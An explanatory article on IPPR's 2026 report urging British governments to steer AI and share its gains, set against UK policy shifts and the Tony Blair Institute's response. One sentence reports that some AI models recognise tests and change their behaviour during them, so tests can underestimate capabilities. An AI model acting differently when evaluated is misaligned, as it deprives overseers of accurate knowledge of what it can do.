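# IPPR's April 2026 warning of a British AI "techlash" and its call to share AI's gains

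## The report and the British politics around it

*Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), by Roa Powell and Carsten Jung, is a report on British and European policy towards artificial intelligence (AI). The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, published it in April 2026. Powell and Jung argue that governments have worked much harder to grow their AI industries than to decide what AI is for and who should profit from it. In a press notice announcing the report on 16 April, IPPR (2026) warned that the UK government in particular risked "being boxed in by AI backlash" unless it shared the technology's benefits with the public.

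### IPPR and the two authors

IPPR is a registered charity that calls itself "the progressive policy think tank", progressive being the usual British word for the broad centre-left. Its staff research policies and try to get governments to adopt them. In the report's opening pages, IPPR takes credit for making the early case for the minimum wage and for proposing a windfall tax on energy companies, meaning a tax on profits that come from luck, such as a jump in gas prices. In its notes to journalists, IPPR calls itself the UK's most influential think tank and says it has former staff in Downing Street, the cabinet and parliament. It also claims to be the source of many of the Labour government's flagship policies, including changes to the fiscal rules (which limit government borrowing), the National Wealth Fund (a state investor), the public energy company GB Energy, devolution, and reforms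 to the National Health Service.

These are IPPR's own claims, and many groups tend to claim credit for a successful policy. But they show that Labour ministers were hearing the criticism from a friendly organisation which, by its own account, had former staff among the people it was warning. The windfall tax and the National Wealth Fund also closely resemble what IPPR now wants for AI.

Powell is a senior research fellow at IPPR, and Jung is its interim associate director for economic policy and AI. Their report is nineteen pages long before the references and draws on two years of IPPR work on AI, including studies of jobs, news and what AI companies choose to build. The report includes a standard disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' alone, but IPPR presented the main recommendations as its own in the press notice.

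### The terms of the debate

Techlash, a blend of "technology" and "backlash", means broad public and political hostility to a technology and the companies behind it. Powell and Jung use the word for hostility to AI. They fear this hostility would push politicians into blunt measures, such as a temporary ban on building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI.

Powell and Jung use "AI acceleration" to mean policy that aims to grow the AI sector and speed up the use of AI. They contrast it with AI safety and governance, which uses regulation and testing to prevent defined risks. Safety policy tends to concentrate on frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Powell and Jung think both approaches leave something out, and propose "AI directionism", in which the state steers AI towards chosen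 public benefits and spreads the gains. For example, they want taxes and subsidies to favour augmentation, where AI makes a worker more productive, over automation, where AI takes over the worker's tasks.

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to control or shape the AI it depends on. Britain relies on foreign companies for much of the underlying technology, which limits its government's say over price, access and design. According to Powell and Jung, governments that pursue sovereign AI usually cite economic growth, national security and strategic leverage as their reasons. They think a stronger domestic industry delivers growth and security fairly directly. Leverage takes more work because a government has to decide what to use it for.

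An equity stake is part-ownership of a company, so its value rises and falls with the company's. Suppose the state pays £10 million for a tenth of a start-up. If the company is later worth £1 billion and the state still owns a tenth, the stake is worth £100 million. If the company fails, the stake is worth nothing. A grant would give the state no share of the success, and a loan would return only the sum lent plus interest. Equity therefore appeals to people who expect AI to create enormous profits but cannot tell how large they will be.

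A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns belong to the public. Norway's, built on oil revenue, is the best-known example. A government can spend the returns on public services, reinvest them, or pay them to every citizen at regular intervals as a citizens' dividend.

"Sovereign" refers to control of the technology in "sovereign AI" and to ownership of the returns in "sovereign wealth fund", which causes some confusion. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund is a state venture fund that buys stakes in young companies in the hope that a few will grow very large. IPPR proposes, in effect, to run it a little more like a wealth fund, with some of the returns going to citizens.

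### From safety to growth

Powell and Jung support their charge of imbalance with a timeline of British and European Union (EU) initiatives from 2023 to 2025, and conclude that Europe has "pivoted dramatically towards acceleration". The British record mostly fits that conclusion, although British policy was less purely about safety at the start than "pivoted" suggests.

The first British entry is the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in April 2023 with £100 million. Foundation models are AI systems that are trained on massive amounts of data and can do a wide range of tasks. The government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt ...* (2023), already contained most of the themes of 2025. It covered safety, but also growth, wide adoption and "sovereign" national capabilities. Ministers cited research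 suggesting that broad adoption could triple the rate of national productivity growth. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure for the models and on buying AI for public services.

Safety became more prominent in November 2023, when Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On its closing day he turned the taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The institute was to test new frontier models before and after their release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023). Its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

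However, only part of the taskforce moved. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the work of finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capabilities stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers had combined safety and growth in one team in April, but by November separate teams handled them, so one could advance without the other.

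Labour won power in July 2024 on a manifesto that pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Within weeks, the government weakened this in the King's Speech (the monarch's formal reading of the government's plans for new laws) to a commitment to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026) describes the change in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*.

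The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* on 13 January 2025, with 50 recommendations for growing the AI sector and spreading the use of AI. Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had advised on setting up the 2023 taskforce, led the work. The plan aimed to invest in computing power, data and other foundations, push adoption across the economy, and make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker". For the last of these goals, it called for "national champions", meaning British companies strong enough to matter in critical parts of the industry. The reasoning was that such companies would benefit the country economically and give it influence over the values, safety and governance of future AI. Powell and Jung grant that the plan also has some directional elements, such as specific missions and plans for public services.

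A month later the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The official release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025), presented AI security as a way to promote growth. Kyle insisted that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Those claims are hard to reconcile with its 2023 remit, which included bias among the risks, because the government now said the institute would not focus on bias. Instead, a new team would work on criminal misuse of AI, alongside the institute's work on weapons and cyber-attacks. The release also announced a partnership with the American AI company Anthropic, which the government credited to its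 "new Sovereign AI unit". The unit that would later run the Sovereign AI Fund therefore existed more than a year before the fund opened.

According to Powell and Jung, the government next delayed the AI bill, or dropped it from that parliamentary session, in June 2025. In July 2025, the government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promised up to £2 billion for computing power, or "compute", over the coming years. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder) put £1 billion of that towards expanding the AI Research Resource, a network of supercomputers for researchers, twentyfold by 2030. Up to £750 million more was for a national supercomputing service in Edinburgh.

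Comparing the £100 million of 2023 with the £2 billion of 2025 overstates the shift towards growth. Sunak's government had already announced around £900 million for compute when it launched the taskforce, and it planned to spend the taskforce's own money largely on building and buying AI. Spending on growth rose, but from a high base. Labour's lost bill is better evidence for Powell and Jung's reading. The party had promised binding rules for frontier companies but had introduced none nearly two years after taking office. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but by November 2025 the European Commission was proposing to ease it.

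### Two announcements on one day

On the evening of 16 April 2026, the day of IPPR's warning, technology secretary Liz Kendall launched the Sovereign AI Fund at an event hosted by Wayve, a British self-driving company. The government had set aside up to £500 million for the fund to back British AI firms. Rachel Reeves, then chancellor (finance minister), called a thriving domestic AI sector one of her three big choices for the economy in the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* (2026).

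Some of what Kendall said that night resembled IPPR's argument. In *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*, Kendall (2026) supported "an active state", acknowledged public "concern and pessimism" about the future, and wanted Britain to reap greater benefits from AI "for all of our people". She differed from IPPR on how those benefits would reach people, relying on successful British companies to bring prosperity and security. She offered no payment to citizens and no rule for sharing the fund's returns.

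Britain already had a sovereign AI fund, though the headline of IPPR's press notice, which calls for a "sovereign AI fund to share economic gains with the public", can suggest otherwise. In the report, Powell and Jung welcome the existing fund as a sign that the state has accepted the idea of taking a strategic stake in AI. They ask the state to go "one step further" by capturing some of the upside and redistributing it. The dispute is therefore about what happens to any returns.

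### The ministers who now decide

In July 2026, three months after IPPR addressed its report to Keir Starmer's government, Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Manchester, replaced Starmer as prime minister. Labour stayed in power, but its priorities changed. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, contrasts Starmer's emphasis on growth, which he expected to come partly from AI, with Burnham's on the cost of living, power for the regions and the funding of social care. Those concerns might make Burnham more open to the case for sharing AI's gains, or he might give AI less attention altogether.

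The new chancellor is John Healey, a former defence secretary. His appointment surprised commentators, according to Professional Pensions' *John Healey named Chancellor of the Exchequer in 'surprise' appointment* (2026). Any plan to pay out public money, or to give up returns that would otherwise go to the Treasury, would need his support. He presented the new government's budget on 28 October.

The AI brief changed less between the two governments. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, already held it under Starmer as a junior minister, so one of the people IPPR was warning in April is still in place. Koopman's *'Fantastic news' as Burnham brings Britain's AI minister into Cabinet* (2026) describes him as a leading advocate of the sovereign AI strategy who argues that Britain should build on its existing strengths instead of trying to copy Silicon Valley. Burnham's promotion lets Narayan attend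 cabinet meetings, but Ball points out that he is not a full cabinet minister. Narayan was still in the post in early December 2026, when Webindia123's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan says childhood in India helped him understand ...* (2026) appeared.

Burnham abolished DSIT, Kendall's old department, and divided its work, arguing that technology runs through the whole economy and should not be confined to one department. The business department took over AI adoption and preparedness. The AI Security Institute went to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and the government's AI incubator, whose engineers build tools for public services, went to the culture department. Ball questions how much of this Narayan will oversee from day to day, and thinks Burnham may have divided AI policy so widely that nobody can manage it.

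## IPPR's case for directing AI and sharing its gains

Powell and Jung have no quarrel with growing the AI industry. They accept that the technology will transform the economy and that Europe has to keep up. Their worry is that voters will turn against the whole project before it has done most people any good. Their argument has five steps:

1. The public is worried about AI and, going by the polls they cite, growing more so.
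2. People see the risks quickly, while the benefits take longer to reach them.
3. Reasonable concern can then harden into opposition to AI of every kind.
4. Politicians who face that opposition come under pressure to adopt blunt measures, from moratoriums on data centres to outright bans on using AI, and lose the room for anything more careful.
5. Governments should therefore move first, by showing people what AI is for and who gains from it.

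Powell and Jung concede that AI's opponents are still fragmented. They include authors fighting over copyright, parents worried about their children's safety, neighbours of data centres, activists who fear a catastrophe, and the boycott movement QuitGPT. A serious accident or a visible wave of job losses could unite them. Much of the evidence that opposition is hardening comes from the United States, where Powell and Jung say a growing group opposes AI on principle. By June 2026, legislators in Maine had approved the first statewide ban on data centres, but the governor vetoed it, according to Katrina vanden Heuvel, the editor of the American magazine *The Nation*.

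Powell and Jung expect politicians to face three risks as AI improves. One is that capabilities are advancing faster than safety. Some models can recognise a test and change their behaviour during it, and standard tests can underestimate what a model can do. Frontier companies have dropped firm promises to hold back their most capable models until they had proven safety measures. To show how fast capabilities are advancing, Powell and Jung cite a March 2026 estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 per cent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled engineer nearly 12 hours.

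Another risk is disruption to jobs. Companies have blamed AI for large layoffs, and many start-ups openly sell it as a replacement for staff. But Powell and Jung say that economic predictions "vary wildly" and think the uncertainty itself makes people anxious.

The remaining risk is that useful AI spreads too unevenly for most people to notice. Britain has a team of government AI engineers and a programme of pilot projects, but many of the projects are small. Powell and Jung's examples include software that helps with planning decisions, sorts replies to public consultations, or converts text to British spelling. They don't think these are a convincing reason to accept AI's dangers. They also want more work on safety, but think it can only reassure people that AI will not harm them.

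### How the argument developed

IPPR had wanted governments to steer AI since at least 2023. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Desikan (2023) complained in *Artificial intelligence for public value creation* that the talks were likely to lack ambition, and asked governments to set out a positive vision of AI as well as a list of harms.

IPPR was using the word "directionism" by February 2025, when Jung (2025) contrasted it with "accelerationism" and "safety-ism" in *The new politics of AI*. Jung mainly compared AI with the car. Los Angeles built highways through established neighbourhoods, and planners understood the social costs only decades later, when they were hard to undo. Jung wanted governments to set a direction for AI before it became similarly hard to change, but not to steer every use. Existing regulators could oversee customer-service bots, while health needed a firm push towards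 preventing illness. Jung argued that where nobody yet knew what a good outcome would look like, as with AI companions, governments should slow adoption and experiment.

By April 2026, backlash had become IPPR's main reason for urgency, and directionism had grown to include redistribution. In 2025, directionism had meant using grants, public purchasing and access to public infrastructure to encourage useful products. Sharing the gains is a newer part of the programme, which is why there is little detail about it.

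The public's role has also shrunk. In 2025 Jung called for much more democratic engagement, with citizens helping to decide AI's direction. Powell and Jung rely more on experts in each sector and leave room for public deliberation before the government expands its biggest projects. This is a slightly odd choice for a plan meant to win over a suspicious public.

### Steering AI towards public uses

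Powell and Jung set out four policy areas, ordered roughly by how far governments have got with them. The first, steering, starts with placing AI engineers in schools, hospitals and local councils. These "forward-deployed" engineers would work alongside frontline staff, look for tasks where AI helps, and build and revise tools on the spot. They would then report to a central team, which would decide what to expand. Frontier companies already send engineers to their customers this way, and Britain's Ministry of Justice has tried it.

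The idea responds to a mismatch IPPR found in health. Technology executives promise cures for most diseases and start-ups concentrate on diagnosis and treatment, while health workers are asking how to improve care in the community. An engineer based with a district nursing team is more likely to hear about that problem than one in a ministry.

Powell and Jung also want the state to pay suppliers for outcomes. Public bodies usually buy hardware or software licences and pay whether or not anything improves. Under outcomes-based procurement, a health authority might instead pay for a fall in hospital admissions, or a school system for keeping more of its teachers. A central purchasing team would pool demand from across government so that suppliers could see a market worth investing in. But admissions also depend on the weather, flu and the state of social care, so the health authority could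 pay a supplier for a fall caused by a mild winter. Powell and Jung acknowledge that the government still has very limited capacity for contracts this sophisticated.

Powell and Jung's most forceful tool is regulation that creates a market. Their model is Britain's zero-emission vehicle mandate, which requires a rising share of each manufacturer's new car sales to be zero-emission. They suggest similarly requiring a rising share of data centres to use AI to move electricity demand away from peak hours. They also suggest compulsory independent audits of high-risk AI products, which would create customers for companies that test AI. The car model suits data centres best because a regulator can count them, while a quota for AI that keeps people healthy would be much harder to write.

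### The 85 per cent figure

Powell and Jung argue that markets will not do this steering on their own. As evidence, they write that 85 per cent of AI applications target general process improvements and only 15 per cent target specific problems in specific sectors. The figures come from Jung and Desikan's *The direction of AI innovation in the UK* (2025), for which they built a database of about 3,200 organisations whose products or services include AI.

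Jung and Desikan started with WAIfinder, a UKRI directory of British AI organisations that gave little more than a short description and location for each. They added 63 firms they thought were missing, including IBM, Palantir and Google Health. They then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to gather current information about every firm from the web, and a language model to sort it into categories.

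GPT-4, an OpenAI model, classified each firm by whether it solved a narrow or a general problem and whether it served one sector or many. Only firms that were narrow on both counts went into the 15 per cent. A company that used AI to detect damp in homes would qualify, but one that sold "AI analytics" to any business would not. The other 85 per cent also includes AI consultancies, which make up about 18 per cent of the database, and firms that sell a general tool to a single sector. The maker of a scheduling assistant designed only for hospitals could therefore count as general.

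Jung and Desikan checked 50 firms and found that the software had used the same sources a human researcher would, and had summarised them accurately. They say this is not a full test and call their findings "indicative and experimental, rather than conclusive". They give no error rate for GPT-4's sorting of firms into general and specific, which produced the 85 and 15 figures. The size of the database also varies, from 3,256 firms in the summary to 3,150 active ones in the appendix, though a difference that small would hardly change the result.

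There are larger problems with using the figure as Powell and Jung do:

- The study counted firms, and they write of applications. IBM counts once, and so does a start-up with two employees.
- It covers organisations that advertise their AI. A bank that quietly builds its own tools, or a council whose staff use ChatGPT, is missing, so the database cannot show how Britain as a whole uses AI.
- A specific product need not be a useful one. Software that sets odds for bookmakers solves a narrow problem in one sector, while a general transcription tool might save doctors hours of typing.
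- There is no comparison with another country, an earlier year or another technology, so it is hard to know whether 15 per cent is low.

Jung and Desikan offer only a hypothesis that specific products have more potential to transform things. Their best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But they also give a good counterexample, electricity. Factories gained little when they first swapped steam engines for electric motors. The large gains came later, when owners rearranged whole factories around the flow of work. General-purpose AI could follow the same path.

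IPPR dropped most of this caution in its publicity. It announced in *First-of-its-kind analysis of more than 3,000 UK AI firms* (2025) that the industry "lacks purpose" and that only 15 per cent of firms focused on "specific societal problems". GPT-4 had sorted the firms by how narrow their products were, not by whether society needs those products.

The two sector studies in Jung and Desikan are better evidence that useful products are missing. Of 200 specialised health offers, 48 were for diagnosis and 24 for prevention, and none were meant to connect health services across a community. Jung and Desikan put diagnosis, drugs and treatment at about two-thirds of the total, but the counts in their table come to 52 per cent. In transport, they judged that only 9 per cent of 211 firms clearly served the government's aim of an efficient, affordable, low-carbon system. This figure depends more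 on their judgement than the health counts do, since the other 91 per cent included firms that help vehicles burn less fuel.

They also found that 22 per cent of all the firms had received public money, including about a quarter of those focused on one sector but only 8 per cent of those with a very broad focus. British grants already go more often to the kind of company IPPR favours, which suggests that the state can direct AI development but that its grants have not yet closed the gaps.

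Some of Powell and Jung's evidence does not depend on the database. They cite DSIT research showing that businesses mostly adopt AI for easy tasks, and an Anthropic study that found several sectors using AI far less than they could. Their case for steering AI could hold without the 85 per cent figure, and would probably be stronger if it relied on the gap in preventive health instead.

### Preparing sectors to use AI

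Even a good tool can fail in an organisation that is not ready for it. In public health, Powell and Jung think the main obstacle is a lack of community services. Health systems already fail to reach many disadvantaged people, and adding AI would widen the gap between those people and everyone else. The government therefore has to build some non-AI infrastructure first. Shortages of computing power and poor data hold back many sectors and get most of the attention, but Powell and Jung think sector-specific obstacles would be the simplest for governments to remove.

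They also want clear standards on responsible use and on who is liable when AI causes harm. If a hospital does not know whether it, the doctor or the software company would be liable, it has a good reason not to buy. Journalists have no agreed rules on how far to use AI, what to tell readers about it, or how to check its output. Regulators supervise clinical health products closely, but wellbeing apps face very few standards, so people struggle to find the ones that work.

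The gap is wider for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Powell and Jung point out that there is no standard way to record what an agent did, so a business may be unable to trace a mistake. This part of their programme would suit accelerationists too, because clear rules would make nervous organisations more willing to adopt AI as well as protect the public.

### Competition and dependence

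Governments will struggle to steer an industry that a few companies control. According to Powell and Jung, Nvidia holds roughly 80 per cent of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, and three companies dominate cloud computing, the business of renting out computing power. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, has found that concentration in the cloud market leaves British businesses with higher costs, less choice and worse service.

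The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 already lets the CMA designate companies with entrenched power and impose rules on their conduct before they do harm. It could, for example, make Google negotiate fairly with publishers whose work appears in its AI answers. Powell and Jung complain that ministers have discouraged the CMA from acting. The government told it to give weight to investment and replaced its chair with a former Amazon executive. The chair of the CMA's cloud inquiry resigned over the slow pace of change. Powell and Jung also want European regulators to coordinate, because a technology company can credibly threaten to leave one country but hardly the whole continent.

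Powell developed the point in IPPR's *Bottleneck Britain* in August 2026. She argues that the law is sound but senior politicians have failed to back it. She asks for new instructions to the CMA that treat bold enforcement as good for growth and prioritise room for new competitors over investment from the dominant companies.

The other half of the competition policy is to support alternatives to frontier models, which only a handful of companies can afford to train. Powell and Jung suggest open-source AI, small models that run on local devices, and specialised systems for science. They cite an estimate by Public First, a consultancy, that open-source AI could be worth £40 billion to Britain over a decade. The Sovereign AI Fund could help by backing companies building AI that benefits the public, as well as those most likely to grow.

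IPPR's *Locked in*, published in November 2026, is more explicit about how little Britain can do alone. Powell, Nayana Prakash and Jung conclude that even ambitious reform is unlikely to give Britain control of any part of the AI supply chain that others cannot do without. They recommend that Britain manage its dependence on American frontier models by pooling capabilities with other middle powers. This dependence limits what directionism can achieve, because a British government can decide what its hospitals buy but has much less say over the models those products run on.

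### Jobs, taxes and a public stake

Powell and Jung offer two ways to spread the gains. The first is to keep people in work. Many countries have increased their tax breaks on software, which gives employers a reason to replace staff instead of making them more productive. Powell and Jung would change taxes and subsidies to reward employers who use AI to augment workers. In the longer term, they would also consider higher taxes on capital income, since AI may shift income from workers to owners. They want more jobs in care and mental health, which AI threatens less, and retraining for people who move into them.

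The tax reform would be hard to administer. If a program lets five people do the work of ten, one employer might dismiss five of its ten staff while another keeps all ten and doubles its output. Both bought the same software, so a tax office would have to check what happened to the staff, perhaps years later, and work out whether the software caused it.

IPPR has since added proposals that rely less on the tax system. *Strike while AI is hot*, by Joseph Evans, published in May 2026, calls for a law requiring employers to disclose their use of AI and consult staff about it. It also proposes a levy to pay for training and representation, and a "portable benefits wallet" that workers would keep when they changed jobs. Half of workers surveyed for the project said they had no say in decisions about AI at work (IPPR, 2026).

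The other way to spread the gains is a public stake. Nobody knows whether the largest profits will go to the companies that build frontier models or to those that use them. Powell and Jung reason that if the state owns shares in both, the public gains either way, so the stake works as a kind of insurance. They would use some of the Sovereign AI Fund's returns for dividends and for help for people likely to lose their jobs. They do not say how much would go to each, or whether every citizen would receive a dividend.

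Powell (2026) presents the fund as one of several plans in *The Consequences Of Inaction On AI-Driven Job Loss Are Coming Into View*. She would consider a tax aimed at frontier companies if they take most of the profits, or raise corporation tax if the gains spread to every company that uses AI. Wealth funds would capture some of the gains in the meantime. She admits that the companies likely to profit most are largely outside Britain's tax base.

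Their location also weakens the insurance argument. The insurance pays out only if the fund owns shares in the eventual winners, and a fund that backs young British companies has no stake in Google or Anthropic. Powell writes of spreading investment "across the AI landscape", which would require a broader fund than Britain has.

### How the press notice differs from the report

Powell and Jung's report discusses the public stake in three paragraphs near the end. IPPR's press notice puts it in the bullet points under the headline, as a call for a sovereign AI fund, even though Britain already had one. Further down, in wording closer to the report's, IPPR asks the government to redistribute windfall gains from "Sovereign AI investments". The notice also covers the engineers, tax reform and competition, but omits liability standards and most of the work of preparing sectors.

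A more serious difference concerns jobs. IPPR told journalists that "significant labour market disruption" was "expected in the next twelve months", without saying who expected it. Powell and Jung make no such forecast. They warn that a visible shock could change the politics quickly, but also stress how much economists disagree. The trade magazine Public Sector Executive repeated the twelve-month claim in *Report warns that government risks ai backlash without sharing benefits*, alongside findings that do come from the report.

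IPPR had used an alarming headline before, titling the press notice for its 2024 modelling of AI and jobs *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI unless government acts*. Jung later summarised the results as ranging from eight million British jobs lost and no economic gain to no jobs lost and up to £306 billion a year in extra output.

In her later article, Powell accepts that forecasts still vary widely and that firm ones will probably come very late. But she argues that governments take a long time to design new taxes and support schemes. If ministers wait until the job losses are certain, they will still be drafting plans when people need the money. This case for acting early does not depend on the twelve-month deadline.

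Powell and Jung write for European governments in general, while IPPR aimed the notice at the British government. This difference hardly matters for the hospital engineers, but it matters more for competition, where the report relies on European countries acting together.

### The weakest step

Almost all of the argument leads to the claim that people will tolerate AI if they can see what it is for and share in the proceeds. Powell and Jung offer very little evidence for this claim. They cite nothing to support their statement that people will accept the risks only if they can see AI's purpose, and they give no example of a dividend or a public stake reducing hostility to a technology.

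IPPR's own list of AI's opponents gives reason to doubt that sharing the windfall would prevent a backlash. Authors who object to AI companies using their books want payment or control, parents want safer products, and people who fear a catastrophe want developers to slow down. A small payment to every citizen would meet none of these demands. The wider programme does better, since audits bear on safety, and competition rules could help publishers. The shared windfall, which IPPR featured near the top of its press notice, may therefore be the part least suited to the purpose.

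The evidence Powell and Jung do have supports the job and consultation policies instead. They cite the policy writer Matt Bruenig for the finding that people would rather governments protected employment than merely replaced lost income, and research suggesting that workers feel less anxious when they have a say in how their employer uses AI. The first finding counts somewhat against the dividend, which is a way of replacing income.

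Timing is also a problem for the dividend. Powell and Jung fear a backlash because AI's harms arrive before its benefits, but young companies also take years to produce returns, if they produce any. A dividend could not reach people before the techlash deepens, as Powell and Jung expect it to. The government could announce now that it will share any future returns, and they may have something like this in mind when they urge ministers to show "whose side they are on", but voters would have to take that promise on trust for years.

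## Other answers to public unease: speed up, slow down or leave it to the market

Powell and Jung think people are uneasy about AI because they can see its risks but not what they will get in return. People who explain the unease differently will probably want a different remedy. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former Labour prime minister, blames much of the unease on distrust of government, and wants the state to adopt AI faster and show results. Ministers have also favoured speed, though since October 2026 they have talked much more about danger. Others think the worry is justified and want to slow or stop AI.

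### The Tony Blair Institute and distrust of the state

The Tony Blair Institute's *Why the AI Techlash Is a Test of Leadership* came out on 15 July 2026, three months after IPPR's warning. It argues that trust in government is low because living costs have risen, public services are failing and infrastructure is weak. Many citizens therefore doubt that their government could manage another big economic change, and AI becomes a focus for worries they already had. The institute concludes that the techlash is "not a rejection of technology itself" but a sign that governments have yet to show they can handle the transition.

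It explains several specific grievances in the same way. People connect data centres with their rising energy bills, and the institute takes the worry seriously "whether or not the causal connection exists". It also points out that many concerns about fraud, harassment and children's safety online long predate the widespread use of AI.

This is plausible, but the institute offers little proof. Its main evidence is that people in India, Nigeria and China trust AI far more than people in Britain, France, Germany and the United States do. It thinks this is because people in emerging economies have heard AI described as a chance for growth rather than a threat to jobs. But these countries differ in many other ways, including how fast incomes have been rising and how many people do office work that AI might take over. A better test would be whether the people in Britain who distrust the government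 also distrust AI, but the institute reports no such comparison.

If the institute is right, IPPR's proposal has a problem, because people who distrust the government have little reason to believe its promise of a future dividend. The institute wants governments to deliver something first and use that to build trust.

### The comparison with nuclear power

The Tony Blair Institute compares AI with nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima frightened the public, and politicians responded with decisions that reinforced the fear. The institute says this contributed to decades of stagnation in nuclear power, which left many countries with higher emissions and without a source of cheap, clean electricity. It fears that governments will repeat the mistake by restricting AI without addressing the causes of public anxiety.

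The comparison with nuclear power is partly awkward for the institute. The nuclear backlash followed real accidents, and the institute accepts that AI has not had an equivalent event. The obvious lesson is to prevent one, which supports strict safety rules at least as much as confident adoption. Fear also explains only part of nuclear power's decline, since reactors became very expensive to build.

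The history of nuclear power raises a further difficulty for both IPPR and the institute. Nuclear power was already supplying electricity to millions of homes when the accidents happened, but this did not protect it. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from reactors before Fukushima and still decided to close them all. One possible reply is that few people knew they were benefiting, because nobody can tell nuclear electricity from any other kind. The institute may be making a similar point when it says people should be able to attribute improvements in public services directly to AI.

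### What the institute would do

The Tony Blair Institute groups its remedies under three headings. The first is to embrace AI with confidence. The Institute says governments should replace bans with what it calls "yes, and" measures, which deal with a public concern while restricting innovation as little as possible. For example, they could use data centres' demand for power to attract investment in a better grid, and have the centres generate and store some of their own electricity. Online, they could target fraud, fake intimate images and risks to children instead of imposing broad restrictions.

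If governments carry on as they are, the institute expects unemployment to rise, wealth to become more concentrated and income tax revenue to fall, just as more people need public services. It therefore wants governments to start developing and testing support for workers now, before the disruption is visible.

The second heading is institutions. The institute doubts that every country needs a comprehensive AI law, but thinks every country needs people who can set standards, buy AI sensibly and notice when something goes wrong. It particularly emphasises AI assurance, which means testing, certifying and auditing AI systems. If a system turns down someone's application for a job or a benefit, that person should know that the system has passed a proper test and be able to challenge the decision.

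The third is delivery, where the institute advises governments to begin with a few narrow uses of AI in services that people deal with often. These should run on top of existing computer systems, avoid hard ethical questions and be ready to use. Quick successes would give ministers the political capital for deeper reform. The institute also warns them against overselling AI, because it will not repair a broken service.

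IPPR shares much of this view. Both organisations want governments to set a direction, produce benefits people can see, prepare for job losses and build a market in independent auditing. Both also regard data-centre moratoriums as a blunt response to a reasonable concern.

Powell and Jung complain that Britain's public AI projects are too small to justify the risks, while the institute wants to start with small projects because they are quick. Each side has a good objection to the other. Faster passport renewals will not reassure someone who expects to lose their job, but an attempt to rebuild community health services around AI could run for years before any patient noticed a difference.

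They also differ over power and money. The institute recognises that people dislike a few companies controlling so much AI, but none of its remedies deals with competition. It mentions "tax and wealth redistribution mechanisms" once, among the ideas that experts have suggested for workers. In effect it would build a more capable state first and settle redistribution later, whereas IPPR wants ministers to commit now to sharing the gains. The institute's order is hard to defend because, if wealth concentrates and income-tax revenue falls as it forecasts, governments will need new ways of raising money fairly soon, and time to design them.

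### The government's growth message

Labour ministers had chosen to speed up AI adoption before either think tank published. In March 2026 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, planned to promise "the fastest AI adoption in the G7", the group of seven large rich democracies, according to the government's announcement *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic big choices*.

Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, made the fullest case for speeding up at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, on 28 April, twelve days after IPPR's warning. In *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) argued that countries pull ahead by mastering the main source of power in their age, which in the past was navies, railways and electricity grids and is now AI. She warned that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60 per cent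 a year earlier. Britain could not make everything itself, she said, so it should become indispensable in a few areas and work more closely with other middle-sized powers.

Kendall's main example was AI chips, a world market she expected to reach a trillion dollars in the early 2030s, so that a British share of 5 per cent would bring in $50 billion a year and create tens of thousands of well-paid jobs. The government followed in June with a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan and £200 million to encourage adoption, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*. The same month, in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), she said the government was "determined to win for Britain on AI".

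Kendall said in April that many people were deeply worried about their jobs and their children's futures, but her response was mainly to warn against holding back. Some people, including in Parliament, had called for a pause in AI. Kendall said this would be "a double betrayal", of British talent and of British interests, and that other countries would carry on and use the technology to Britain's disadvantage.

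This is a good argument for having an AI industry, but a much weaker reason for worried workers to expect a share of its earnings. Kendall did not mention IPPR in this speech or in the one she gave to launch the Sovereign AI Fund on the day of IPPR's warning. Ministers may have responded directly to the report elsewhere.

### Burnham's government and the turn to safety

Andy Burnham's government began with much the same message. Within days of taking office in July, it set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, to direct AI strategy and spread the technology through public services. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named the Covid-19 Vaccines Taskforce as a model because it had a clear job and answered to the prime minister. Burnham said he wanted AI to bring "good growth in every postcode". At the end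 of August, HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) announced a £100 million competition for British start-ups with AI that would help public services.

Ministers were less sure what to do about the risks. On 1 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was still looking for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism" and thought there was too much doomerism in Westminster, according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). A week later, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government hoped to lead the world on regulation but was struggling to agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

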